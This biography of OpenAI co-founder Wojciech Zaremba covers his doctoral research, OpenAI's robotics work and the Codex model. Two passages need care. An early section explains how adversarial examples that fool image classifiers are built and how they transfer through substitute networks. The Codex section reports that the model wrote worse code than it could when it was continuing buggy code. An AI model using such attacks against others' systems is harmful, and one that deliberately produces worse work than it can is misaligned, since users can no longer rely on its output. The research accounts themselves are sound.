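# Wojciech Zaremba: a professional biography

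## Education and doctoral research, to 2015

Wojciech Zaremba is a Polish computer scientist and a co-founder of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Since March 2026 he has been Head of AI Resilience at the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. "AI resilience" is the Foundation's name for society's defences against the risks of AI, beyond the safety of any one model.

Zaremba was born in 1988 in Kluczbork, in southern Poland. He won a silver medal at the 2007 International Mathematical Olympiad in Vietnam, then studied mathematics and computer science at the University of Warsaw. He also studied at École Polytechnique, near Paris. During these years he interned at the chipmaker Nvidia, according to a University of Warsaw profile that gives no date for the internship.

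Sources disagree about where Zaremba earned his master's degree. In *Alumni Q&A with Wojciech Zaremba, Co-Founder of OpenAI*, an interview for New York University from about 2023, Ward says Zaremba finished a master's at École Polytechnique in 2012. But Warsaw's archive of diploma theses holds his master's thesis from the same year, on the statistical modelling of brain recordings, along with bachelor's theses from 2010 and 2012. The archive is good evidence that he earned a master's in Warsaw, but it doesn't rule out a second one from Paris. The university's profile describes him as a graduate of both institutions without specifying which degree he earned at each.

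Zaremba enrolled at New York University in September 2013, according to Ward. Some biographies start the doctorate in 2012, but that was the year he began looking at programmes. He wanted to work on deep learning, an approach to AI that, by his account, only three universities in the world were then cultivating: Toronto, Montréal and New York. This leaves out the Swiss group of Jürgen Schmidhuber, who co-invented the kind of network Zaremba used for much of his doctoral work. Zaremba told Ward that the adviser decided his choice. His adviser was Rob Fergus, the only one named on the title page of the thesis. Biographies often list Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field at the same university, as a second supervisor; in the thesis, Zaremba thanks LeCun among several others. During the doctorate he also spent about a year at Google Brain and another at Facebook AI Research, the two companies'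 deep learning groups.

### Neural networks in brief

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called parameters. A training procedure adjusts them using examples, so nobody writes the rules by hand. The network takes in a list of numbers, such as the pixels of an image, multiplies it by a table of parameters, and applies a simple non-linear function to each result, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. These steps form a layer, and the next layer repeats them on the output with a new table. Without the non-linear function, all the layers would be equivalent to a single multiplication, so extra layers would add nothing.

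Neural networks are usually trained by gradient descent. A formula called the loss measures how wrong the network's answers are, and calculus gives the direction in which each parameter should move to lower the loss. The procedure repeatedly moves every parameter a small step in that direction. Deep learning is the training of networks with many layers. In his thesis, *Learning Algorithms from Data* (2016), Zaremba explains why depth helps even though two layers can in principle approximate any continuous function. The number of parameters needed to tell whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones grows exponentially with the string's length in a two-layer network, but only linearly in a sufficiently deep one.

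A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one step at a time, using the same parameters at every step and carrying a memory forward. Most of Zaremba's experiments used a type called long short-term memory (LSTM), which has separate memory cells whose contents it can keep, overwrite or read out. Later in the doctorate he took up reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards for good outcomes, without being shown the right action.

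### Adversarial examples

Three months after Zaremba enrolled, he was second of seven authors on the paper that named adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, often imperceptibly, so that a neural network gets it wrong. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) disproved the plausible assumption that a network that recognises an image will also recognise a copy that looks the same to the eye.

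Their method starts with an image x that the network classifies correctly, each pixel being a number between 0 and 1, and with some wrong label, say "ostrich". The aim is to find the smallest change r for which the network labels x + r an ostrich. An exact answer is hard to compute, so the authors minimised a sum of two terms instead:

c|r| + loss(x + r, "ostrich")

The first term grows with the size of the change, and the second grows as the network's output gets further from "ostrich". The constant c sets the balance between them, and the authors searched over its values for a small change that still flipped the label. The process is much like training, except that the parameters stay fixed and the pixels change.

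Zaremba and his co-authors made AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, label randomly chosen pictures as ostriches by altering them with an average distortion of about 0.0065. Random noise has no comparable effect. In a test on handwritten digits, the network still classified about half the images correctly when noise made them hardly readable to a person, but it misclassified all of them after adversarial changes roughly one-sixteenth as large.

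To test whether the effect was specific to one network, the researchers split 60,000 training digits into two halves, trained networks separately on each half, and showed one network the images they had altered to fool another. The smallest effective alterations transferred weakly. A network trained on the other half misread 5.9% of the altered images, against 2.4% of images with random noise of about the same size. When the researchers enlarged the alterations by about 40%, the error rate rose to 43%, against 2.7% for noise. The enlarged alterations transferred most strongly between two networks of different shape trained on the same half, where the error rate reached 98%.

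If networks trained on different data share the same blind spots, the fault lies in something common to the method or the task, and training a new network will not remove it. Shared blind spots also let an attacker fool a system without having access to it. The attacker can train a substitute, find an altered input that fools it, and use the same input against the original system.

Szegedy and colleagues guessed that the blind spots exist because adversarial images might be extremely rare yet lie close to almost every ordinary image, much as rational numbers lie close to every real number. They said they had no deep understanding of how often such images occur. They also calculated an upper bound on how much each layer of AlexNet can magnify a small change. Small bounds would guarantee that no adversarial examples exist, but the bounds were between 2.75 and 11 per layer, too large to show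 whether such examples exist. As a first attempt at a remedy, they mixed adversarial examples into the training data of one digit-reading network. Its error fell below 1.2%, compared with about 1.3% for the best standard technique. That error was measured on ordinary digits, so it does not show how well the network resists attack.

The same paper also examined a common way of interpreting a network, which is to look at the images that most excite a single unit (one of the numbers inside a layer). It reported that random mixtures of units picked out sets of images that looked just as meaningful, and concluded that the information is in the layer as a whole and not in its individual units.

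The paper lists Zaremba at New York University and has no note of work done at Google, although accounts of his career often place it in his time there. Three of his co-authors were employed at Google, including Ilya Sutskever, with whom he later co-founded OpenAI. The paper became the most widely known of his student years, with over 19,000 citations, according to the University of Warsaw.

### Dropout in recurrent networks

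Two papers from the autumn of 2014 reflect his time at Google Brain. The earlier one concerns overfitting, in which a network fits its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. Dropout was already the standard way to reduce this in ordinary networks. It randomly sets some of the values passing through the network to zero during training, so that the network cannot depend on any one of them. Dropout worked badly in recurrent networks because their memory passes through the same connections at every step, so the damage from the zeroed values builds up.

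In *Recurrent Neural Network Regularization*, Zaremba, Sutskever and Vinyals (2014) applied dropout only to the connections that run upwards from one layer to the next, not to those that carry memory between time steps. In a two-layer network, information about an early word passes through dropout three times on its way to a prediction, once on entering each layer and once on leaving the top, however many time steps ago the word appeared. Dropout therefore still adds noise during training, but the network can retain information over many time steps.

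Dropout helped most in language modelling, the task of predicting the next word. The usual measure is perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words that would leave the same uncertainty, so lower is better. With a standard training set of about 929,000 words, perplexity on new text fell from 114.5 to 78.4. Much of this improvement came from using larger networks. The best network without dropout had only 200 units per layer because larger ones overfitted, while dropout made it possible to use 1,500. English-to-French translation also improved but remained worse than that of an established phrase-based system. In image captioning, one network with dropout did about as well as ten averaged networks without it, so dropout saved computation more than it improved quality.

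Zaremba and colleagues acknowledge that Pham and others had developed the same dropout method in 2013 for handwriting recognition, and describe their own work as a rediscovery tested on a wider range of problems. *Bayesian Sparsification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) credits both groups with the first successful use of dropout in recurrent networks, and lists later methods that extend it to the memory connections that the 2014 method avoided.

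Zaremba also helped search more than ten thousand recurrent network designs to see whether the LSTM, which looks rather ad hoc, was the best available. Zaremba reports in the thesis that one design beat it on some tasks but not all. Adding one to the setting that controls how readily the LSTM forgets was enough to close the gap with its main rival.

### Learning algorithms from data

In his thesis, Zaremba asks whether a network can learn a rule or only memorize many cases. He defines an algorithm as any function that a short program can express. Long addition fits this definition, but translating Polish words into English does not, because a program would have to store the word pairs one by one. For Zaremba, a network understands addition, rather than having memorized examples, if it can add numbers longer than any in its training data.

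The first attempt was *Learning to Execute*, the other Google Brain paper of 2014. Zaremba and Sutskever (2014) trained an LSTM with about 2.5 million parameters to read short Python programs character by character and write the programs' output.

One of their examples has five lines. The first sets j to 8,584, and a loop in the next two adds 920 to it eight times, making 15,944. The fourth line adds 1,500 and stores the result, 17,444, in b. The last prints b plus 7,567, which is 25011. The network receives only the program's characters and the correct output, and at first it has no information about what "+" or any other character means. Scrambling the alphabet would therefore not make the task harder for the network, though a human could no longer follow the program.

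Training on hard programs from the start went poorly, so the authors tried a curriculum, an ordering of examples by difficulty. They measured difficulty by the number of digits and how deeply the operations were nested. The obvious curriculum, starting with one-digit numbers and moving up whenever progress stopped, sometimes did worse than no curriculum. Drawing examples of every difficulty at random did better. On the programs, combining the two worked best, with each example drawn from either the current stage or the random mixture. They hypothesized that a network trained only on five-digit numbers spreads those digits over its whole memory and must then rearrange everything to fit a sixth, while including a few hard examples from the beginning keeps some memory free.

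With the combined curriculum, the network reached 99% accuracy in adding two nine-digit numbers, counted by character. For each character, the network was given the correct earlier digits, even where it had got them wrong. Zaremba and Sutskever say the score would almost surely be lower if the network had to write the whole answer unaided. If its errors were independent, 99% accuracy per character would mean a mistake in about one in ten of these sums.

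In the sample outputs that Zaremba and Sutskever print, the best-trained network tends to get the first and last digits right and the middle ones wrong, which looks more like estimation than calculation. It gave 5229 for 5997 − 738, which is 5259, and 48009 for a loop whose answer was 48369. It was usually correct when the answer already appeared in the program and it only had to pick it out. Zaremba and Sutskever say they do not know how far the network relied on memorization, since the test programs came from the same distribution as the training ones. The programs also had no loops inside other loops, because the network could read each program only once.

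Zaremba judges the same results more harshly in his thesis. The networks failed on numbers longer than those in training, so they had not learned addition. Averaging several networks did not help, which suggests that the errors were not occasional slips in an otherwise correct method. He concluded that more computing power was unlikely to solve even this problem without changes to the learning algorithms. This conclusion is surprising given his later work on very large language models, although those models changed the methods as well as the scale.

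His own remedy was to give the network tools. In *Reinforcement Learning Neural Turing Machines*, Zaremba and Sutskever (2015) connected a network to an input tape, an output tape and a memory tape, and mentioned databases, search engines and theorem verifiers as other tools a network might learn to operate. Ordinary training requires information about how a tool's output varies with its input, which a search engine does not provide, so they used reinforcement learning. The design can in principle carry out any computation, but Zaremba concedes in his thesis that it solved no task that required this ability.

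The fullest results come from his year at Facebook AI Research. In *Learning Simple Algorithms from Examples*, Zaremba, Mikolov and colleagues (2015) placed the digits of a sum on a grid, as a child would write them, and let a network move a reading head over the grid one square at a time. To add two numbers, the network had to learn to read the top digit, move down, read the digit below, write the sum and remember any carry, then move to the next column. It earned a reward of 1 for each correct digit, and the attempt ended at the first mistake.

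The training method was Q-learning, in which the network estimates the total future reward of each possible move and takes the move with the highest estimate. The standard version failed on most of the tasks, so Zaremba and his co-authors made three changes. They divided the estimate by the number of digits still to be written, which put long and short problems on the same scale. They updated the estimates using the rewards from several moves in a row, which were more reliable than the network's estimates. They also added a penalty that lowered the estimates for wrong moves. The table gives the share of ten training runs that ended with perfect answers to 50 test problems.

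| Task | Standard Q-learning, 100 digits | All three changes, 100 digits | All three changes, 1,000 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reversing a sequence (network without memory) | 0% | 90% | 90% |
| Adding two numbers | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| Adding three numbers (extra curriculum) | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| Multiplying by a single digit | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Addition at a thousand digits is an advance on the 2014 network, which could not go beyond its training lengths. But multiplication failed at that length, and the reversing task shows what was going wrong. The correct method is to move right until an end marker appears, then copy the symbols while moving back. Networks with memory, trained on sequences of up to ten symbols, learned instead to turn round after about ten steps. A network with no memory could not count steps, so it had to use the marker, and it succeeded.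 Larger memories generally made results worse. The same failures appeared when the researchers supplied the correct moves during training, so reinforcement learning was not the cause. Zaremba and colleagues call it disappointing that no single network could do all the tasks.

A later chapter of the thesis searches directly for short programs, using a learned model to suggest where to look, instead of storing an algorithm inside a network. The goal was to find faster ways to compute formulas in linear algebra. For example, if A is an n by n table of numbers, computing the sum of all the entries of A multiplied by its transpose takes about n³ steps when done directly. The search found a method that takes about n² steps by adding up the columns of A first and then multiplying the resulting single row by the transpose. For some families of formulas it found such shortcuts up to the fifteenth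 degree of complexity, well past the point where random search failed, but on the hardest family it found none beyond the fifth. A simple count of which operations tend to follow one another often guided the search better than the neural network did.

Zaremba submitted the thesis in May 2016, several months after he co-founded OpenAI. He thanks its members in the acknowledgements.

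## Co-founding OpenAI and leading its robotics research, 2015 to 2020

The idea for OpenAI began at a dinner in August 2015. The guests included Elon Musk, the investor Sam Altman, Ilya Sutskever, and Greg Brockman, formerly chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe. Brockman writes on his blog that he and Altman then began assembling a team. Zaremba, still a doctoral student, first heard of the plan from Brockman in New York. In *What could make AI conscious?*, a 2021 interview on the podcast Gradient Dissent, he recalls oversleeping for their 5 p.m. meeting because he did his research at night and went to bed around 6 a.m. He told Brockman that Sutskever was one of the most important people to recruit. Sutskever already knew of the project from the dinner, but Brockman likewise writes that the group still needed a technical visionary.

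The recruits met in Napa, California, in November 2015. Altman asked everyone at the table for their answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humans see no sign of aliens in such a large universe. Zaremba says the others had sophisticated opinions, and he decided he wanted to work with them. They also discussed artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can do any intellectual work a person can. In Wisdom 2.0's *OpenAI Co-Founder, Wojciech Zaremba, Shares How OpenAI Was Built* (2025), a recorded talk, he says AGI was a "dirty word" among researchers at the time. He thought it was inevitable and would matter enormously, because a digital brain can be copied and many copies can learn in parallel. In the podcast he gives two motives that were more personal. He enjoyed solving hard puzzles, as he had in mathematics, and he didn't want this excitement to end up destroying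 something of value. He gave both accounts years later, when OpenAI was already famous.

One of Zaremba's memories has some independent support. He says the founders used a whiteboard to list the problems they would have to solve, and that two of them, unsupervised learning (learning from unlabelled data) and reinforcement learning, turned out to be the core of today's systems. He has forgotten the rest of the list. In Tech Brew's *On OpenAI’s 5th birthday, we chatted with co-founder Greg Brockman* (2020), Brockman recalls a three-point plan from the same month with the same two items, followed by "gradually learn more complicated things".

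Zaremba turned down a good deal of money to join OpenAI. Shortly before the launch, competitors made him a flurry of offers worth two or three times what he considered his market value. He told Wired in 2016 that the sums were "borderline crazy", according to *Only 4 of OpenAI’s 11 Founders Are Still With the Company* (2024), an Observer article. Musk was worried about the same competitors. In an email of 22 November 2015, reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, he urged Brockman to announce $1 billion in funding, because $100 million would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. Zaremba says his mother doubted that OpenAI would give its staff free food, as Google did.

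Zaremba was one of OpenAI's eleven founders, and he joined a project that others had started. OpenAI (2015) announced its launch on 11 December, eleven days after his 27th birthday, with Sutskever as research director, Brockman as chief technology officer, and Altman and Musk as co-chairs. Zaremba appears last in an alphabetical list of seven "other founding members". Some profiles incorrectly describe him as one of three originators and give his age as 25.

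### OpenAI Gym

OpenAI's first widely used product was Gym, research software that provides a collection of test environments for reinforcement learning. Zaremba was the last of seven authors on the paper that introduced it, *OpenAI Gym* (Brockman, Cheung and colleagues, 2016). The environments share one interface, so researchers can run the same learning program on any of them. A website let people post and compare their scores. Gym became the de facto standard in the field, according to *Gymnasium* (2024), which describes the version that other developers now maintain.

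### Learning in simulation

Zaremba spent his first years at OpenAI leading its robotics research. The plan was to apply reinforcement learning to physical machines, but training on them takes too long. A system that learns by trial and error often needs hundreds of thousands or millions of attempts. *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (Tobin, Fong and colleagues, 2017) estimates that this could take thousands of hours on a real robot. The early attempts are close to random, so they can also damage the hardware. A simulator avoids both problems. It can run on many computers at once, and it provides the exact position of every object, which someone would otherwise have to measure.

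But skills learned in a simulator tend to fail on the real machine, because the simulator is wrong in many small ways. Gears have slack, parts bend and wear, and rendered images lack the richness and noise of real camera images. Roboticists call this difference the reality gap. Tuning the simulator to match a particular robot is slow and error-prone, and the simulator leaves out some physical effects altogether.

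Domain randomization is an alternative that does not require an accurate simulator. The researchers train the network in many simulated worlds, each with randomly chosen properties. The network cannot rely on the quirks of any one world, so it has to learn a method that works across the whole range, which includes the real world if the range is wide enough.

Tobin and colleagues, with Zaremba as fifth of six authors, tested this on the modest task of finding an object on a table from a single camera image. They gave every surface a random colour, gradient or checker pattern, with no attempt at realism. They also varied the lights, moved the simulated camera within a small box, and added up to ten irrelevant objects. The trained networks then located eight kinds of geometric block in 480 real webcam images with an average error of about 1.5 cm, which was accurate enough for a robot to pick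 objects out of clutter. This was still several times the 0.3 to 0.5 cm error in simulation, so randomization had narrowed the reality gap without closing it. The error also grew for some objects when others partly hid them, reaching 3.2 cm for a tetrahedron.

MIT Technology Review's 2019 profile, *Wojciech Zaremba*, gives him too much credit for the hypothesis that varied simulations could prepare a network for reality. Tobin and colleagues themselves cite several earlier uses of the idea, including one in which Sadeghi and Levine trained a drone to avoid collisions in randomized simulations and then flew it in real hallways. The OpenAI group added precision and training that used no real images.

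### The hand that turned a block

The next step was to randomize the physics as well as the pictures. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) used the Shadow Dexterous Hand, a five-fingered robot hand with 24 joint movements. It had been on sale since 2005, but few people used it because it was hard to control. The hand had to turn a block on its palm to match a target orientation. After each success a new target appeared, until the hand dropped the block, ran out of time or reached 50 successes.

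The system used two neural networks. One estimated the block's position and orientation from three cameras. The other, called the policy, used this estimate and the positions of the fingertips to choose how to move each joint, about twelve times a second. During training, the policy received a reward for each movement that brought the block closer to the target, plus 5 points for reaching it, and lost 20 points for dropping the block. Without any human demonstrations, it learned several grips that people use, although it tended to use the little finger for delicate ones, which has an extra joint movement on this hand.

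The researchers varied the block's size by up to 5%, its mass by up to half, and the friction of surfaces by up to 30% in each simulated attempt. They also added delays, sensor noise and small random pushes to approximate effects missing from the simulator. The policy was an LSTM, the type of recurrent network that Zaremba had used throughout his doctorate. With its memory, the policy could infer the block's properties from the first few seconds of handling and adjust to them. In 80% of cases, the researchers could tell from the memory's contents after five seconds of simulation whether the block was larger or smaller than average.

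The policy needed about 3 years of simulated experience to learn the task in a single unvaried simulation, and about 100 years with all the randomizations that made it robust. With 384 machines running simulations in parallel, the 100 years took 50 hours. OpenAI trained the policy with the same software it had used for its bots in the video game Dota 2. Zaremba says in the podcast that a big surprise of the Dota project was that existing methods worked at sufficient scale. In his thesis, he had been more pessimistic about what more computing power could do.

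On the real hand, the policy had a median of 13 consecutive successes over ten trials, which ranged from one success to the limit of 50. A policy trained without randomization had a median of 0, and leaving out only the physical variations or only the added effects reduced the median to 2. A policy without memory had a median of 3.5. The samples are small, and the hardware broke so often that the team ran some trials at different times on a robot altered by repairs. Still, the difference between 13 and 0 is hard to attribute to luck. The same policy reached a median of 50 in simulation, so the reality gap remained. The skill was also narrow. The team retrained the policy to turn an eight-sided prism, with a median of 5, but could not get more than a few rotations with a ball.

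### The Rubik's Cube

The block result was fragile. When the team reran the 2018 policy about a year later, after modifying the hand and the laboratory set-up, the median fell from 13 to 2. People had spent months manually tuning the ranges of variation to one particular robot, and the ranges no longer suited it.

Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, replaced the manual choice with a procedure they called automatic domain randomization. Each property of the simulation, such as friction or the size of the cube, has a lower and an upper limit, and the simulator picks a value at random between them. At first the two limits are equal, so there is only one simulated world, set to match measurements of the real robot. The procedure then repeats these steps:

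1. Choose one property at random and fix it at one of its limits, while all the others vary as usual.
2. Measure how well the policy performs there, over enough attempts to give a reliable average.
3. If the average is above a set threshold, move that limit outwards. If it is below a second, lower threshold, move it back inwards.

Training therefore becomes harder only as fast as the policy improves. By the end, simulated gravity ranged from 6 to 14 metres per second squared (the true figure is 9.8), and the heaviest cube weighed more than four times as much as the lightest. The authors measured the overall breadth of variation as an average over all d properties:

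breadth = (1/d) × [ln(high₁ − low₁) + … + ln(high_d − low_d)]

Here "high" and "low" are the two limits for each property, and ln is the natural logarithm. Greater breadth went with better performance on the real hand. The cleanest test used the old block task to compare two policies of the same design that trained for about two weeks each, one with the manual ranges and one with automatic ones. They did about equally well in simulation, but on the robot the policy trained with manual ranges had a median of 1 success, compared with 11.5 for the other. A policy that trained for longer and on more machines reached 42.

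A Rubik's Cube is much harder to handle than a block because its faces jam unless they are well aligned. The team reduced the task to two operations, turning the top face by 90 degrees and flipping the whole cube to bring another face to the top. A standard program, the Kociemba solver, worked out the sequence of moves, and the network carried them out. Training took several months and used roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience. That figure includes training done while the team was still changing the simulator and the network, so a single run without those changes would need less.

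For the tests, Akkaya and colleagues had the hand scramble a solved cube, which takes the same kinds of movement as solving one and is easier to set up. All ten trials of each policy used the same sequence of 43 operations, made up of 26 turns and 17 flips. The table leaves out one intermediate version of the long-trained policy.

| Randomization and training time | How the system sensed the cube's faces | Median operations completed | Trials completing at least half | Trials completing all 43 |
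|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual, two weeks | Sensors inside the cube | 2 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Automatic, two weeks | Sensors inside the cube | 3 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Automatic, several months | Sensors inside the cube | 22 | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Automatic, several months | Cameras only | 10.5 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

"Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand" reports a best result of 60% success on a cube that needs 15 turns and 20% on one that needs 26. Almost every scrambled cube has a solution shorter than 26 quarter turns, so the second figure describes a nearly worst case. However, it rests on two successes in ten trials, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. The table also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from automatic randomization. After two weeks, the policies with automatic and manual ranges were almost equally bad at the cube, and the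 team trained only the automatic version for months. The evidence for automatic randomization comes mainly from the experiments with the block.

The policy also adapted while it worked. In 10,000 simulated trials, the first flip took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which settled at around 4 seconds each. When the researchers erased the policy's memory mid-trial, it slowed down and then recovered. When they disabled a joint, failures jumped and then gradually declined. The real hand could still make several moves while wearing a rubber glove, with some fingers tied together, or while someone poked the cube with a toy giraffe, but the team did not measure how reliably it did so.

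According to the contribution statement, Zaremba led the team and was one of six people who set the research direction. The statement credits the first version of automatic domain randomization to Marcin Andrychowicz, Matthias Plappert and Raphael Ribas, and does not list Zaremba among those who wrote the paper.

### Whether the hand solved the cube

Gary Marcus, a psychologist and prominent critic of deep learning, objected at the time that a conventional algorithm had chosen the moves, so the network had learned to handle a cube but not to solve one. The facts are not in dispute, since Akkaya and colleagues name the solver when describing the task and write that the key problem was "sensing and control", not finding the solution.

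That is OpenAI's best answer, and it is a good defence of the research, because computers had long been able to find the moves and having a network learn them would have added little to robotics. It is a weaker defence of the presentation. The title refers to solving a Rubik's Cube, and the abstract does not mention the solver, the success rates or the sensors inside the cube. A reader who stopped there could easily conclude that a neural network had worked out the puzzle and that the hand usually succeeded.

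Other robots could already solve the cube, but Akkaya and colleagues point out that engineers had built them only for that purpose, whereas theirs was a general-purpose hand. However, the team still trained each policy for a single task. Although the training method carried over from the block to the cube, the policy for one was of no use for the other.

### Closing the robotics team

According to the Observer article, the robotics team ended in 2020. Zaremba made this public in the 2021 podcast, calling it "a reveal". He said that he had disbanded the team himself, that the decision had been hard, and that he did not regret the years spent on robotics. By then he was already managing other teams, and his work moved to code and language models.

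He attributed this to a shortage of data. He said that when OpenAI started in robotics, the team expected to go very far with reinforcement learning and data it generated itself. He had since come to believe in pre-training, in which a network learns from a huge body of existing material, for example by predicting the next word of a text, before learning particular tasks. He estimated that this made intelligence a hundred times cheaper. Robots had nothing comparable to the internet text that language models could learn from.

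The team's thirteen thousand years of simulated practice involved only one hand and one cube, so it could not teach a robot about kitchens, tools, or anything else the team had not built into the simulator. Zaremba thought that powerful video models might eventually fill the gap. He also noted that video takes far more computing power to process than text, and that such large models might be too slow to control a robot in real time. He said that if he were running a robotics company, he would choose a simple task with a large market, hire many people to operate robots, record a million examples of the movements, and train a network to imitate them. His team had taken nearly the opposite approach, using no human demonstrations.

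Zaremba told the podcast's host that he still strongly believed in the approach, and that a company with robotics as its mission would probably have continued. But OpenAI's aim was AGI, and he thought other fields were more promising for reaching it.

Other researchers continued the work. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey of the field, traces a line of research on turning objects in a robot's hand back to OpenAI's block and cube, and reports that reinforcement learning in simulation is still the main method for such skills. Later systems can turn objects of unfamiliar shapes with the palm facing down. Language models have also taken over some of the design work. DrEureka, for example, uses them to choose the ranges of randomization, and has matched the settings that human experts chose.

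## Code, language models and public input, 2020 to 2024

After closing the robotics team, Zaremba managed research on language models, which can predict and write text. In *Wojciech Zaremba: OpenAI Codex, GPT-3, Robotics, and the Future of AI*, a 2021 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that he directly managed two closely linked teams, one working on language and the other on Codex, a model that writes computer programs. Other teams ran the data centres and put the models into service.

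OpenAI's publications describe narrower roles for Zaremba than profiles do, which often credit him with Codex, GitHub Copilot and the GPT models as a whole. The 2020 paper on GPT-3, the language model from which Codex descends, does not list him as an author. The Codex paper lists him last of 58. The last author of a machine learning paper is often a senior researcher, which fits his job as manager, but six other people share the credit for the main contribution.

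Copilot is a tool that suggests code while a programmer types. GitHub, the website where many programmers store and share their work, released it in the summer of 2021. In a post signed by Zaremba and Brockman, OpenAI (2021) says it "built and launched" Copilot "in partnership with GitHub". On Fridman's podcast, Zaremba says that OpenAI worked with GitHub, which developed the product. Either way, his team contributed the underlying model.

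The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) names Zaremba "human data lead". Human data consists of answers that people write for a model to imitate and their judgements of the model's own answers. In 2021 he had told Fridman that GPT-3 went wrong in long texts because it had never trained on its own mistakes, and human data is one way to provide that training. The report also lists him as a contributor to the model's coding ability, tests of that ability, and software that uses one model to grade another. Jerry Tworek led the work on code.

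OpenAI's o1 is a 2024 model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI lists Zaremba as one of seven leaders of the model's reasoning research, with Tworek in overall charge. Zaremba was also one of four people who did internal red teaming, attacking the model to find its weaknesses before others did.

### Training a language model on code

GPT-3 could write simple Python programs without being trained specifically to do so. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, tested how much better a specialised model would be. They collected Python files from 54 million public projects on GitHub in May 2020. After they removed files that looked machine-generated or had extremely long lines, 159 gigabytes remained.

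They then further trained GPT models of up to 12 billion parameters on these files. The models still learned to predict the next token, a short piece of text such as a word or part of one. Python uses indentation to show which lines belong together, so the team added special tokens for runs of spaces, which reduced the number of tokens needed to represent the code by about 30%.

To the researchers' surprise, models that had first learned from ordinary text ended up no better at programming than models that started from scratch, although they learned faster. Chen and colleagues suggest that the collection of code was so large that the earlier training no longer affected the final result.

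In the earlier paper "Learning to Execute", Zaremba had trained a network to work out a program's output by itself. Codex instead writes the program, which an ordinary computer then runs.

### HumanEval and pass@k

Researchers had usually graded such models by comparing the text of a program with a reference solution. This works badly because many different programs do the same thing. "a + b" and "b + a" give the same sum, while "a − b" differs from "a + b" by only one character and is wrong. When Chen and colleagues scored Codex's programs by textual similarity to the reference, wrong programs often scored higher than right ones.

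The Codex team tested the model's programs by running them, rather than by measuring how closely they resembled a known solution. Their test, HumanEval, contains 164 problems, each with the first line of a function, an English description of what it should do, and an average of 7.7 checks that a correct function must pass. Codex solved one of the easiest problems, adding one to every number in a list, about 90% of the time. It solved a harder one, undoing a simple scrambling of letters, about once in 200 attempts. The team wrote all the problems by hand because GitHub already held solutions to many published exercises, which Codex could have seen in training. Passing the checks doesn't prove that a program is right for every input, but it is much better evidence than resemblance to a known solution.

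The measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k programs written by the model passes all the checks for a problem. To estimate it, the researchers have the model write a larger number of programs, n, and count the number that pass, c. Then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of possible selections that contain only failures. Suppose the model writes five programs and two pass. There are ten ways to choose two of the five, and three of those pairs contain only failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 3/10, or 0.7. A tempting shortcut is to take the success rate of 2/5 and compute 1 − (1 − 2/5)², which gives 0.64. On average the shortcut comes out too low. Chen and colleagues used 200 programs per problem and averaged the results over all 164.

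GPT-3 solved none of the problems with one attempt at each. Smaller GPT models, with up to roughly 3 billion parameters, solved near 0% even with 100 attempts per problem. The table compares Codex with GPT-J, a model from outside OpenAI whose training text was about 8% code.

| Model | Parameters | Solved with 1 sample | Solved with 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 11.6% | 27.7% |
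| Codex | 300 million | 13.2% | 36.3% |
| Codex | 12 billion | 28.8% | 72.3% |
| Codex-S | 12 billion | 37.7% | 77.5% |

Codex-S had extra training on correct stand-alone functions like those in the test. The paper's abstract gives a slightly lower figure of 70.2% for the large Codex model with 100 samples. Specialised training mattered more than size here, since the small Codex model beat one with 20 times as many parameters.

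The last column overstates how useful the models are as everyday tools. It counts a problem as solved if any of the 100 programs passes, but a programmer without ready-made checks cannot tell which one passes. When the researchers instead picked the program that Codex-S had assigned the highest average probability, it was right 44.5% of the time. Codex did much worse on competition-level tasks from another collection, solving 0.02% with one sample and about 3% with a thousand.

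### Faults and risks

Codex was trained on hundreds of millions of lines of code, far more than any programmer reads in a career, yet Chen and colleagues expected a strong student to outperform it after one introductory course. Codex also had trouble with instructions that combined several steps. When the researchers built descriptions from simple steps, such as "convert the string to lowercase", each additional step cut the success rate by a factor of two to three. A person who can follow two such steps can usually follow ten. In another test, the description said to subtract 4 from two of four numbers and then multiply all four together. Codex subtracted 4 from only one of the two and never multiplied all four.

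The most important finding for safety concerns alignment, which means making an AI system's behaviour match what people intend. Codex wrote worse code when the code it had to continue contained subtle bugs. Instructions to write correct code did not close the gap, which grew with the size of the model. The likely explanation is that Codex had learned to continue text in the most typical way, and bad code is typically followed by more bad code. Chen and colleagues distinguish this from incompetence, because the model was capable of writing better code. They expected the problem to get worse as models improved.

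"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" warned that Codex could write insecure programs and, with certain prompts, racist comments. The paper concluded that Codex did not make malicious software much easier to produce, and reported that it copied code from its training data less than 0.1% of the time. Its main practical advice was that people should review what Codex writes.

OpenAI retired the original Codex models in March 2023 and reused the name in 2025 for agents that carry out whole programming tasks. By late 2026, AI was writing a large share of the new code at the leading AI companies, with engineers directing and reviewing the work.

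### The case for iterative deployment

Zaremba told Fridman that he shared people's concerns about AGI. He favoured iterative deployment, in which a developer releases a series of slightly better models and lets the public try and criticise them. He said that developers do not fully understand what a new model can do, so outsiders who probe it will find things the developers missed. He also worried about an "overhang", a growing gap between the systems a company holds and those the public has seen. If the company then released a powerful system all at once, the release might have a "random chaotic impact on the world". He said he had seen gradual release work many times but named no cases.

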